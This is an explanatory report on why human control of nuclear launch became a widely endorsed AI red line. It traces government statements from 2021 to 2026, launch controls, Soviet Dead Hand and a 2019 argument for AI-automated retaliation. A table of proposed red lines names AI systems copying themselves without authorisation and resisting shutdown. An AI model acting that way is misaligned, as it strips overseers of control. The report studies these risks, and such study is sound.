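# Why Human Control of Nuclear Launch Became the Most Widely Endorsed AI Red Line

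## What the rule says and who has endorsed it

Seven of the world's nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people, not artificial intelligence, will decide whether to use their nuclear weapons. Five of them are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the only nuclear-weapon states recognised by the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). India and Pakistan, which built their weapons outside the treaty, have made similar statements. Israel and North Korea have not. The pledge to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons has no single text. Since 2022, governments have made it alone, in pairs and in small groups, in slightly different words.

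Writers on AI policy call a rule of this kind a red line, meaning a use or behaviour of AI that states or other bodies rule out altogether. The pledge may also be turning into a norm, which is an expectation governments share about how states should behave, whether or not it is written into law. A red line doesn't require that shared expectation, so a campaign group can declare one on its own.

### From warning to launch

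The decision to use nuclear weapons comes in the middle of a chain of six steps. Outsiders know the American version best. Other nuclear-armed states differ in the details, but each needs equivalent steps to answer an attack.

1. Detection. Satellites pick up the heat of a rocket engine soon after launch, and ground radars pick up the missile itself some minutes later.
2. Assessment. Crews at warning centres compare the signals and judge whether the attack is real, how large it is and where it is heading.
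3. Advice to the leader. Commanders brief the leader over a secure line and set out the responses that planners have prepared in advance.
4. Decision. The leader chooses one of the responses, or none.
5. Transmission of the order. The leader proves his or her identity with a code, and a command centre sends a short encrypted order to the forces.
6. Execution. Crews in missile silos, submarines and bombers check the order against codes of their own and launch.

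The people, procedures and systems that carry out this work make up nuclear command, control and communications, which specialists shorten to NC3. Time is short throughout. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a submarine near the coast takes less. Once detection, assessment and briefing have used up their share, a leader who believes an attack is under way may have ten minutes or less in which to choose. (A leader who means to strike first is under no such pressure, and the chain then starts at the third step.)

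AI could be used at any of these points. Software that distinguishes missile plumes from sunlight on clouds would be part of early warning, which consists of the satellites, radars and crews behind the first two steps. Software that summarises reports or ranks possible responses for a president would be decision support, which sorts information or suggests options but leaves the choice to a person. Automated launch would go much further by letting a machine start a nuclear strike without a fresh human decision. The fourth step would then either disappear or happen long beforehand, when somebody switches the system on.

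Two phrases from the debate over robotic weapons describe the person's role. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet that this Washington research and advocacy group last reviewed in July 2026, uses the US Department of Defense's 2012 definition of a human in the loop. Under that definition, an operator has to select and authorise specific targets before the weapon can engage them. More generally, a system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person authorises the action, while a system with a human on the loop acts by itself unless a person steps in to stop it. The difference matters greatly for a nuclear force, because a system with a human on the loop would go ahead with a launch if the leader said nothing.

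The phrase "human in the loop" comes from debates about who picks the target and who fires when drones and missile defences are used, and it doesn't fit nuclear launch perfectly. A president chooses from a menu of plans, based on reports from crews and sensors, and other people carry out the order. A promise to keep a human in the loop therefore doesn't specify which of the six steps must involve a human, and governments have answered that question differently.

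### The record from 2021 to 2026

The proposal came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that the US Congress set up in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and its recommendations were not binding, even on the US government. According to the Arms Control Association, the commission recommended in January 2021 that key states affirm as their policy that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". It also wanted the United States to hold separate talks with Russia and China about how AI might affect stability in a crisis.

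Britain was the first nuclear-armed government in the association's compilation to adopt the idea. In its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, it committed to ensuring that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", however it used AI in its strategic systems, and it encouraged the other nuclear powers to make the same commitment. The strategy is government policy, so a later government can change it.

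The sentence that most later texts copy appeared about six weeks later, in a three-page working paper that France, Britain and the United States submitted to the NPT review conference, a meeting held every few years to assess the treaty's progress. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), dated 29 July, the three governments promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their own decisions on nuclear use. The promise is the seventh of nine items on reducing nuclear risk, between one on keeping weapons safe from accidents and one on secure lines between capitals, and the paper never uses the words "artificial intelligence". The governments described the promise as "[c]onsistent with long-standing policy".

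A working paper has little formal weight. A government submits one in the hope that the conference will take up its ideas. France, the United Kingdom and the United States offered their list as material the conference could endorse, but the 2022 meeting endorsed nothing and closed without an agreed final document after Russia objected to the draft.

In October 2022 the Biden administration put the promise into its Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out an administration's nuclear policy and guides the executive branch until the next review. The administration committed to keeping a human "in the loop", again for every action critical to informing and executing the president's decisions, including decisions to end nuclear use as well as to begin it. The following year the administration cut a similar sentence from a declaration on military AI that it was asking other countries to join.

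The pledge gained wider support in September 2024, when about 60 countries endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" at the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Seoul, part of a series started by the Netherlands and South Korea. The blueprint repeated the 2022 wording almost exactly and called such control "especially crucial". Most of the countries that endorsed it have no nuclear weapons, but the Arms Control Association lists four that do: the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan. China attended but did not endorse it. The blueprint is voluntary, requires no ratification and has no body to monitor compliance.

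China endorsed the principle two months later, when Xi Jinping met Joe Biden in November 2024. The two leaders affirmed the need to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and discussed the care that military AI requires. The statement appeared in an account of the meeting, and neither man signed an agreement. It is still probably the most important endorsement, because every nuclear-armed state that had explicitly made the pledge until then was an American ally or partner, while Xi was accepting it in his own name as the leader of a rival nuclear power. The wording was shorter than the Western formula and mentioned only the decision itself. The following month, Congress wrote a version of the principle into a defence law.

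Russia set out its position separately, in a comment on UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 on military AI. In the comment, which the Arms Control Association dates to December 2024, Russia described human control over weapons that use AI as an important constraint and placed responsibility for the use of force on the human who decides. The comment dealt with weapons in general, and it objected to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements. Pakistan's reply to the same resolution addressed nuclear weapons directly. It noted that some states had committed themselves to human control over nuclear use, and called this "a principle Pakistan supports and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse". In the NPT, "nuclear-weapon states" means the five recognised powers, which do not include Pakistan, so on a strict reading Pakistan backed the principle and asked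 others to adopt it without committing itself. That omission is less important than it looks, because Pakistan also endorsed the Seoul text.

In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, the Chinese government wrote that human beings must bear ultimate responsibility and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control. The quoted passage does not single out nuclear weapons, so the sentence from the Biden meeting remains China's most specific commitment in the association's list. In February 2026, Indian Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri gave a speech to the Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating forum in Geneva. One sentence of it was as plain as any of the other statements: "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control".

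The next NPT review conference ran in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, as the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) gave the dates. Members submit national reports to these conferences on how they are carrying out the treaty, and three of the five recognised powers used theirs to restate the pledge:

- The United States promised to retain a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. This mattered because the Trump administration had replaced Biden's and could have let the promise lapse. American diplomats drew attention to their new report from the conference floor, in the statement of the United States (2026), as evidence of openness, though not to this line in particular.
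- Russia reported, in an unofficial translation, that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", under strict oversight by the country's highest political and military leaders. This is Russia's clearest statement on nuclear weapons as such.
- France recalled the commitment of 2022 in a section on control over its weapons and the decision to use them.

The conference had three such reports before it but did not produce a common sentence, so they remain separate national documents. The Arms Control Association's magazine judged in *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) that the meeting had failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons at all. *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026) reported that the conference as a whole ended without consensus.

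| State | Key words | Where and when | Kind of document |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | a human in the loop "in all cases" | National report to the NPT conference, May 2026; earlier versions from 2022 | Executive policy |
| United Kingdom | "human political control" at all times | Defence AI strategy, June 2022; joint paper, July 2022; Seoul text, 2024 | National strategy, working paper, voluntary summit text |
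| France | "human control and involvement" | Joint paper, July 2022; Seoul text, 2024; recalled in its 2026 national report | Working paper, voluntary summit text, national report |
| Russia | human judgment plays "a decisive role" | National report to the NPT conference, 2026 | National report |
| China | "human control over the decision" | Xi–Biden meeting, November 2024; a general statement on weapons in the November 2025 white paper | Leaders' statement, policy paper |
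| India | decisions "will remain under human control" | Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | Speech |
| Pakistan | "a principle Pakistan supports" | Seoul text, 2024; reply to UN resolution 79/239 | Voluntary summit text, submission to the UN |
| Israel | none found | | |
| North Korea | none found | | |

No treaty appears in the table, but international law sometimes holds a state to a promise it made alone. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice found that France had bound itself to stop testing in the atmosphere when its president and ministers publicly announced that it would. The test was whether France had meant to take on an obligation, and the UN's International Law Commission later added that the terms must be clear and specific. Some versions of the pledge are worded as promises. The United States, Britain and France wrote that they "will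 maintain" control, and India said that decisions "will remain" in human hands. Russia described what it already does, China and the United States jointly affirmed a "need", and Pakistan supported a principle. The American, British, French and Indian statements therefore offer some support for a binding commitment, and the Russian, Chinese and Pakistani ones very little, but even in the first four nothing in the wording suggests that the governments thought they were taking on a legal duty.

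The Arms Control Association calls the result "a broad but loose consensus", which seems right. In January 2022 the leaders of the five recognised nuclear powers showed that they could agree on a joint statement, declaring that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, but they have never issued one in support of human control.

### Israel and North Korea

Neither country appears in the association's compilation. Israel is probably absent because it has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and a promise about who will decide to use them would amount to an admission. Its silence is not evidence of how it would make such a decision.

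North Korea's case is more troubling because its written policy on launch authority is close to the opposite of the rule. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces puts them under the sole command of the country's leader, which is a very concentrated form of human control. But the law also provides that if an enemy attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" under a plan fixed in advance. The law does not mention AI, and "automatically" could well mean that officers have standing orders to fire, but it could also cover launch by a machine. Either way, the strike would not need a new decision by the leader, and a government that wants its enemies to believe in such a strike has a reason not to promise that a human will decide on every launch.

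The seven states that have made the pledge own roughly 99 per cent of the world's nuclear warheads, based on estimates from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. It put the world total at some 12,200 in January 2025, of which the two holdouts, Israel and North Korea, held about 90 and 50 respectively.

### The last weeks of 2026

On 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen and issued a four-point joint declaration. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which gives the full text, repeats the formula that a nuclear war cannot be won and commits the three countries to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It doesn't mention AI or human control, although Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were a good thing, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration'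 from unprecedented summit* (2026). A sentence on human control of nuclear weapons would have been the first joint statement on the subject by all three of the largest nuclear powers. Its absence suggests that none of them thought the point worth drafting, even though Putin said, according to Reuters, that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. It does not show that any of them has changed its mind.

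The second event came from the opposite camp, the countries that have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty, in force since January 2021, bans the weapons for its members, who held their first review conference in New York in the week that ended on 4 December. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that speakers at a forum before the conference warned that using AI in defence systems could leave decision-makers less time to weigh their options and calm a crisis. A Mexican diplomat, Braulio Fausto, also spoke on a panel about the risks of building AI into nuclear weapons systems.

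Edith Lederer of the Associated Press, in the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), reported that the treaty's 75 parties used the conference to call on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons. The parties warned that AI and other new technologies in command, control, communication and early warning systems "could elevate the risks associated with nuclear weapons". Nearly 150 of the UN's 193 members attended, including 26 that have signed the treaty without ratifying it and 46 that came as observers, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states did.

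These governments are numerous, but they have no nuclear weapons and have renounced them by treaty, so the call requires no concession from them and no change to their forces. It is also their second choice, because they want the weapons eliminated, whoever or whatever controls them. In their declaration, quoted by Jiji Press in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), they attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence". Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference had influenced the absent nuclear powers. But her examples, a new British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear test veterans and a wider French law on compensation for test victims, do not concern command and control.

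### Is it the most widely endorsed?

Measured by votes at the United Nations, resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons have wider support than human control of nuclear launch. The General Assembly has voted every year since 2023 on these weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, with large majorities in favor. In December 2025 the full Assembly adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The 2026 resolution had the support of 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

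In the UN General Assembly, a resolution on AI in nuclear command and control received less support than one on autonomous weapons. The Assembly's disarmament committee voted on both on 6 November 2025. The autonomous weapons resolution got 156 votes, with 5 against and 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The nuclear resolution got 115, with 8 against and 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. When the full Assembly adopted the nuclear resolution in December as resolution 80/23, no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

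No state has yet agreed to give anything up by voting for the autonomous weapons resolution, so a government can in good faith support more talks and go on building the weapons. The 2025 text called on states to complete the "elements of an instrument" with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In November 2026 they ended with an agreement to hold more talks and no firm commitment, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's version, under the same title (2026), added that opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, had weakened the outcome and left open whether any future rules would be binding.

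Which governments dissented matters more than how many voted in favour. Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that Russia and North Korea were among the three states that opposed that year's resolution, and that China, India and Israel were among the fifteen that abstained. It noted that several of these eighteen states had been investing heavily in autonomous weapons. More than 160 governments support work towards a rule, but some of those with the most to give up do not. Fewer governments have backed the nuclear pledge, but they include seven of the nine that could break it.

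In November 2021 the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. It is a stronger rival to the nuclear pledge than the autonomous weapons votes are. The recommendation states flatly that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. That looks like a red line, it has far more governments behind it than the nuclear pledge has, and many of them could cross it. (The United States and Israel had left UNESCO and took no part.) If "endorsed" means that a government joined in adopting a text, UNESCO's red line is the most widely endorsed.

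Two things count against that reading. First, the states adopted one long recommendation as a package, and none had to publicly apply the sentence on surveillance to itself, whereas the nuclear powers each made a statement about their own weapons or endorsed a short text on the subject. The US statement has also survived a change of president. Second, conduct has not followed the UNESCO text. China, which adopted it, has continued to run facial-recognition surveillance cameras on a national scale. As far as outsiders can tell, none of the seven states behind the nuclear pledge lets a machine decide on a nuclear strike. Compliance proves little if the rule requires nothing new, but an endorsement that governments openly disregard proves even less.

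So human control of nuclear launch is the "most widely endorsed" red line only in the sense that no other proposed red line has explicit, individual statements from so large a share of the states able to cross it. The best-known list of proposals to compare it with comes from the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people signed the call, and more than 70 organisations supported it. The signatories asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with real enforcement, by the end of 2026. They left the choice of lines to governments, though the organisers gave eight examples.

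| Line suggested with the Global Call | How far governments have gone |
|---|---|
| No delegating nuclear launch authority, or critical command decisions, to AI | Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states accept human control over nuclear use; no binding agreement |
| No weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Large UN majorities for further talks; no agreed prohibition |
| No social scoring or mass surveillance by AI | UNESCO recommendation of 2021; the European Union bans some forms of social scoring by law |
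| No AI that passes itself off as human | EU law requires disclosure; no worldwide text |
| No uncontrolled release of AI agents able to attack critical infrastructure | A 2015 UN norm covers attacks by states themselves and does not mention AI |
| No AI that helps to develop weapons of mass destruction | Treaties ban chemical and biological weapons; in 2024 a group of 27 states and the EU named such help from AI as a severe risk |
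| No AI that copies or greatly improves itself without human authorisation | The same group named unauthorised copying as a sign of severe risk; no ban |
| No AI that people cannot shut down | EU law calls for a means of stopping "high-risk" systems; no general ban |

The strongest law in the table is the EU's AI Act of 2024, which bans social scoring and enforces the ban with heavy fines. No nuclear power has done nearly as much for the pledge. But the Act applies only to those who do business in the EU, and the Chinese and American governments have accepted no such rule for themselves. In the lower half of the table, governments have mostly just named a danger. The 27 states issued their statement at a meeting in Seoul in May 2024, separate from the military summit there that September. They committed to working out where the thresholds of severe risk should lie, but China did not join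 them.

The organisers cited the understanding between the United States and China as proof that great powers can agree on a red line, but that understanding covers just part of the nuclear red line they proposed. Xi and Biden spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the organisers' wording also includes "critical command-and-control decisions".

The number of parties that would have to agree also differs widely between red lines. Only nine governments can break a rule on nuclear launch, and each already keeps its weapons under tight central command. Any competent software company can build a chatbot that poses as a person, and dozens of armed forces can buy or build an autonomous drone. A rule on either would have to cover actors who have never taken part in arms control negotiations, and many of them would have to give up something they want.

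## What nuclear states gave up by agreeing

The officials who drafted the pledge have mostly described it as a statement of what their governments were already doing. A government that reserves the nuclear decision to one leader, and has spent decades stopping anyone else from taking it, gives up little by promising that a machine won't take it either. The history of launch controls supports this account for most of the seven states. They still gave up something small, because automated launch has had serious advocates and a state might gain something by threatening it.

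### Controls older than AI

In September 1948 Harry Truman approved a policy paper, NSC-30, that left any decision to use atomic weapons to the president. His successors had to enforce that rule. By about 1960 the United States had placed thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them on allied aircraft with only a few American guards nearby, and a local commander or an ally could probably have used one without the president's approval. In 1962 John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks for these weapons. The locks, called permissive action links, block the arming circuit until someone enters a code. The crew doesn't have the code until higher command sends it with the order to fire, and on later models several wrong guesses disable the weapon.

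The two-person rule guards against a single crew member who is deranged, disloyal or mistaken. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls, and each of the two people must know the procedure well enough to notice if the other departs from it. In the underground capsules that control America's land-based missiles, two officers check the order against sealed codes and then turn their keys at the same moment, at switches too far apart for one person to turn both. Normally a second capsule has to send a matching command before any missile launches.

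Other nuclear-armed states use different hardware but follow much the same principle. Russia's published nuclear policy gives the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, and India's 2003 doctrine gives it to a council that the prime minister chairs. China has traditionally stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, so a missile commander could not have launched a nuclear strike without help from a separate organisation. Britain relies on several officers acting together to launch its submarine missiles, rather than on American-style coded locks. Each submarine also carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister in case an enemy has destroyed the government in London.

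Pranay Vaddi, who ran arms control policy at Joe Biden's National Security Council, said on the ChinaTalk podcast *Nukes and AI* that such controls aim to ensure a weapon never goes off without authorisation and always works when the leader wants it to. Leaders have selfish reasons to prevent unauthorised launches. If they hand over launch authority, they lose the greatest power of their office and accept the risk that a frightened or rebellious subordinate will start a nuclear war. Autocrats, who have to worry about their own generals, may have even more reason to keep that authority. A machine wouldn't plot against anyone, but it could make a mistake, and nobody could call it and persuade it to change course.

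The "always" requirement favours looser control over launch. If an enemy's first missiles kill the leader, the controls that prevent an unauthorised launch could also prevent retaliation. The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) point out in *Out of the Loop* that, for this reason, American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave some commanders authority to launch in certain circumstances. Those presidents still delegated the decision to people rather than machines.

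The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Once someone switched it on, sensors checked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If they detected one and communication with the leadership had failed, launch authority passed to an officer in a protected bunker. Soviet planners had considered removing even that officer, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Pairing AI and Nukes Will Lead Our Autonomous Doomsday*, and a former commander of Russia's missile forces has said Perimeter still works.

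### What officials said about the pledge

American doctrine already gave authority over nuclear operations to a person. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) quotes its definition of nuclear command and control as the exercise of that authority "by the President". In 2022 the United States, Britain and France wrote that their promise was consistent with long-standing policy, and American officials went on repeating that claim. In March 2023 the State Department (2023) told reporters that its new declaration on military AI, which then included the nuclear promise, built on existing Defense Department policy and practice. Tarun Chhabra, a technology director at the National Security Council, said in the summer of 2024 that keeping autonomous systems away from launch decisions was "a long-stated U.S. policy", according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*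 (2024).

Governments like to present a new promise as existing practice because it makes them look responsible and avoids questions about what has changed, so an informal account is more useful than an official one. Chris McGuire, who worked for the National Security Commission on AI and then at the White House, recalled on ChinaTalk that in mid-2021 he suggested that the United States publicly say it would not use AI for nuclear decisions. Defense Department colleagues found the idea weird and wondered why anyone would do that. He said the sentence got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review almost because they had "bigger fish to fry". This is one man's memory of his own proposal, but it suggests the Pentagon was not planning an automated launch system, since officials would have resisted giving one up.

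McGuire also said that he and his colleagues spent a long time looking for another military decision that must always stay with a human, and found no clear candidate. The Defense Department expected to gain too much from automation elsewhere and was uncomfortable with further limits. It accepted a red line only on nuclear launch, where it had little at stake. The drafters still protected the uses of AI that they valued in nuclear systems. McGuire called it "profoundly wrong" to read the commission's recommendation as a ban on AI throughout nuclear command and control, because he expects AI to bring large benefits in early warning.

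### An American case for automatic launch

Nearly three years before Britain made the first version of the pledge, two American writers on deterrence, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), called in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* for a system that the pledge would rule out. They argued that the time available for a decision was shrinking. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States, and ballistic missiles had already cut that to half an hour or less. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might leave six minutes between launch and impact, and radar might not detect a stealthy cruise missile in time. An enemy who believed it could kill the president or cut communications before any order went out might be tempted to try, even though America's weapons were in working order.

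Their remedy was to have the president decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose the approved response that fitted it, and direct the forces to carry it out. They stressed that this went beyond Perimeter, because the machine would assess the incoming threat itself.

Lowther and McGiffin compared an automated system with three other options. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains, and retaliate afterwards, but it would have to accept the deaths of many Americans first. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming, an option they called antithetical to American values. Or it could place missiles close to its rivals, so that they were also short of time and had a reason to negotiate, though one power could wreck the talks by refusing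 to take part. Lowther and McGiffin were more tentative than their title, writing that the United States "may need" an automated system and that their main concern was the shrinking of decision time, whichever option the country chose. They also admitted that a program can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, but can't practice nuclear war that way.

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and later wrote the 2025 article on nuclear command and control, said at a conference that September that he had read the piece. Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019) quotes his reaction as "No. We do not." He called himself the strongest possible supporter of AI across the Defense Department but said nuclear command and control was the one area where he paused.

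*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) gives a fuller reply, arguing that the threat is overstated. Russia's new Avangard glide vehicle is hard to track, but over a long flight it is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so the president would have more time. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, threatens ports and coastal cities, but not a command base in Nebraska. Cruise missiles off the American coast have been a danger for decades. Whatever happened on land, some American missile submarines would be at sea and able to retaliate.

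O'Brien also doubted that a machine could handle unreliable evidence. An enemy has every reason to feed false data to American sensors before a war, and to attack the sensors and their communications once it starts. A Go program, by contrast, is given the exact position of every piece. This part of the argument is weaker now, because AI systems handle ambiguous material far better than they did in 2019, but they still can't recover the data lost when an enemy destroys a satellite. O'Brien preferred cheaper and better understood measures, such as mobile command posts, a letter of instructions in each submarine, as in Britain, and aerial refuelling for the president's aircraft.

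The exchange did not settle how the United States should respond to faster missiles. Reiner and Wehsener (2019), in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, complained that public debate had barely moved beyond Terminator GIFs and exasperated tweets. But O'Brien had the better case on automatic launch. Submarines already provide most of what Lowther and McGiffin wanted from a machine, because they let a president retaliate the next day instead of having to decide in six minutes.

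### Threats that nobody can take back

Lowther and McGiffin wanted automation to make retaliation certain. Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether it could also help a state coerce another. Threats against a nuclear-armed country are hard to make credible, because it knows that carrying them out would probably be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window has a good chance of winning if the other driver sees it, because only the other driver can then swerve.

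Political scientists call this tying one's hands, and leaders have milder ways of doing it, such as making a threat in public, so that backing down would embarrass them at home, or putting their forces on high alert. But in each case somebody still has to choose to launch, and the opponent can hope that this person will lose their nerve. A computer will launch when the conditions are met, unless its programmers designed it to weigh the consequences, so an opponent who understands this should take the threat more seriously.

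Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three survey experiments in Britain. All respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. They then read another version in which he threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or elsewhere in Europe if NATO did so. In one form of this threat, Putin kept control of the launch, and in the other, he announced that AI would launch automatically once Russia's warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft anyway, and said whether they would support NATO doing so.

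The first survey stated explicitly that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The second omitted that sentence because a real system might have an override. The third used the milder wording with members of Parliament, who each saw both the automated threat and the one Putin controlled, in random order. The table compares the two threats.

| Who answered | Was the automated threat more believable? | Were people readier to back down? | Did they expect more accidents? |
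|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes: estimated chance of nuclear use about 12 points higher | Yes: 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, against 10.9% | Yes: about 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | Not clearly | Yes |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No: 39.1% against 38.5% | Slightly: 0.18 points on a seven-point scale | No: 28.2% against 26.3% |

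Much of the effect came simply from mentioning nuclear weapons. In the first survey, the share of people who thought nuclear use likely rose from 35 to 56 per cent when Putin made an explicit threat of either kind instead of the vague warning. Support for using missiles and aircraft fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Automation increased the effect somewhat among the public but little among the MPs, who more closely resemble the people a real threat would have to frighten.

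Oddly, the MPs thought a machine no more likely to fire than Putin, yet they were slightly more willing to give way to it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates with nobody to bargain with, or may have found a retreat easier to justify to voters. They did not test either explanation in their survey. The result is also fragile. The statistical tests seem to have looked only for a difference in the predicted direction, and even then the shift on the seven-point scale was barely statistically significant.

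A survey can't reproduce a crisis, in which a government would consult its allies and might respond with threats of its own. The larger problem is that the surveys removed a doubt that could easily make the tactic fail, by telling respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automated system was switched on. A real opponent can photograph a missile silo, but it can't easily see whether software is running or whether Putin has kept a hidden off switch. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that such uncertainty could weaken the threat and leave it to later research. They also found that explicit nuclear threats increased the British public's support for military spending, which is a disadvantage for the state making the threats. They do not recommend automation, and they suggest international limits on it as one remedy.

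### What the option was worth

The seven states have renounced two uses of automated launch: retaliation even if the leadership is killed, and threats that the leader could not easily withdraw. The pledge probably restricts the threats more. An automated threat is useless unless the enemy knows about it, and a government that has promised to keep humans in control can't announce one without openly breaking its promise. A secret retaliation system could exist for years despite the pledge without outsiders noticing. This is an inference from Schelling's logic, and no government has tested it.

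Neither use would help the United States much. McGuire argued on ChinaTalk that the country loses little by leaving the first nuclear decision to the president, because it has planned extensively for an attack on its leaders and expects its crews to obey a lawful order. He said taking the human out would add substantial risk for minimal benefit. But he thought Russia automated because it did not trust its people to fire, and that a system that can act after a strike on the leadership might be preferable for such a government. Britain and France keep submarines at sea for the same purpose as the United States, so they have little need for an automated system.

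The option of automating nuclear launch is more useful to a state that has few weapons, has a leadership that one strike could wipe out, or wants to frighten a stronger enemy. North Korea fits that description best, and it has not made the pledge. China and Russia, which have long worried about an American first strike, made it later than the three Western powers. Governments therefore agreed roughly in order of how little use they had for the option, though two of the three Western powers were also promoting the pledge.

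### The sentence that disappeared in 2023

Other governments did not quickly accept the commitment when the United States offered it to them, even though agreeing seemed to require them to give up very little. On 16 February 2023, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague, the State Department launched a voluntary Political Declaration on the military use of AI. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* highlighted the declaration's sentence on nuclear weapons as a central proposal. That sentence repeated the Western promise of 2022 almost word for word, but as advice for all states.

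Eight months later, no endorsements had been announced, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law. VOA reported that Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, was still emphasising human control of nuclear weapons on the sidelines of that year's UN General Assembly. On 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the declaration. Steene and Jenks (2023) reproduce the final text with a commentary in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. It did not contain the sentence on nuclear weapons.

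Jenkins explained the change at the United Nations on 13 November. She said many governments had welcomed the sentence, but consultations had shown that the link between AI and nuclear weapons needed much more discussion. The United States removed the sentence so that it "did not become a stumbling block for States to endorse". Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023) quoted that explanation and counted 45 other endorsing countries by mid-November.

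The removal and Jenkins's reason for it are on record, but the names of the governments that objected are not. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* assumed that China was one of them but could not identify the others or their concerns. China still didn't endorse the declaration after the change, so if Washington hoped to win Beijing over, it failed. The edit makes more sense as a concession to governments that were close to endorsing, most of which had no nuclear weapons. One guess is that these non-nuclear governments disliked a sentence that seemed to accept nuclear use as long as a human ordered it; another is that they wanted to keep nuclear policy out of a text about AI.

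The timing also doesn't prove that the sentence had discouraged governments from endorsing the declaration. Other parts of the text changed between February and November, when it went from twelve measures to ten, and the United States may have held back its list of supporters until the text was final. The episode does show that the United States valued a longer list of supporters more than keeping the nuclear promise in the declaration. It could drop the sentence without giving up its own promise, which remained in the Nuclear Posture Review.

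### Why China and Russia waited

Before Biden met Xi Jinping in California in November 2023, the *South China Morning Post* reported that the two were poised to pledge a ban on AI in the control of nuclear warheads. Joe Wang, a former official at the State Department and the National Security Council, told Breaking Defense that such a pledge was the "lowest-hanging fruit" in relations with China. The leaders agreed only that experts should discuss AI. In the summer of 2024, the White House disclosed that China had refused to make the commitment, and in September China declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint. Xi accepted the principle in November 2024, after about two years of American effort by Vaddi's account. China's reasons for its earlier refusals are not well documented, so outsiders have had to infer them.

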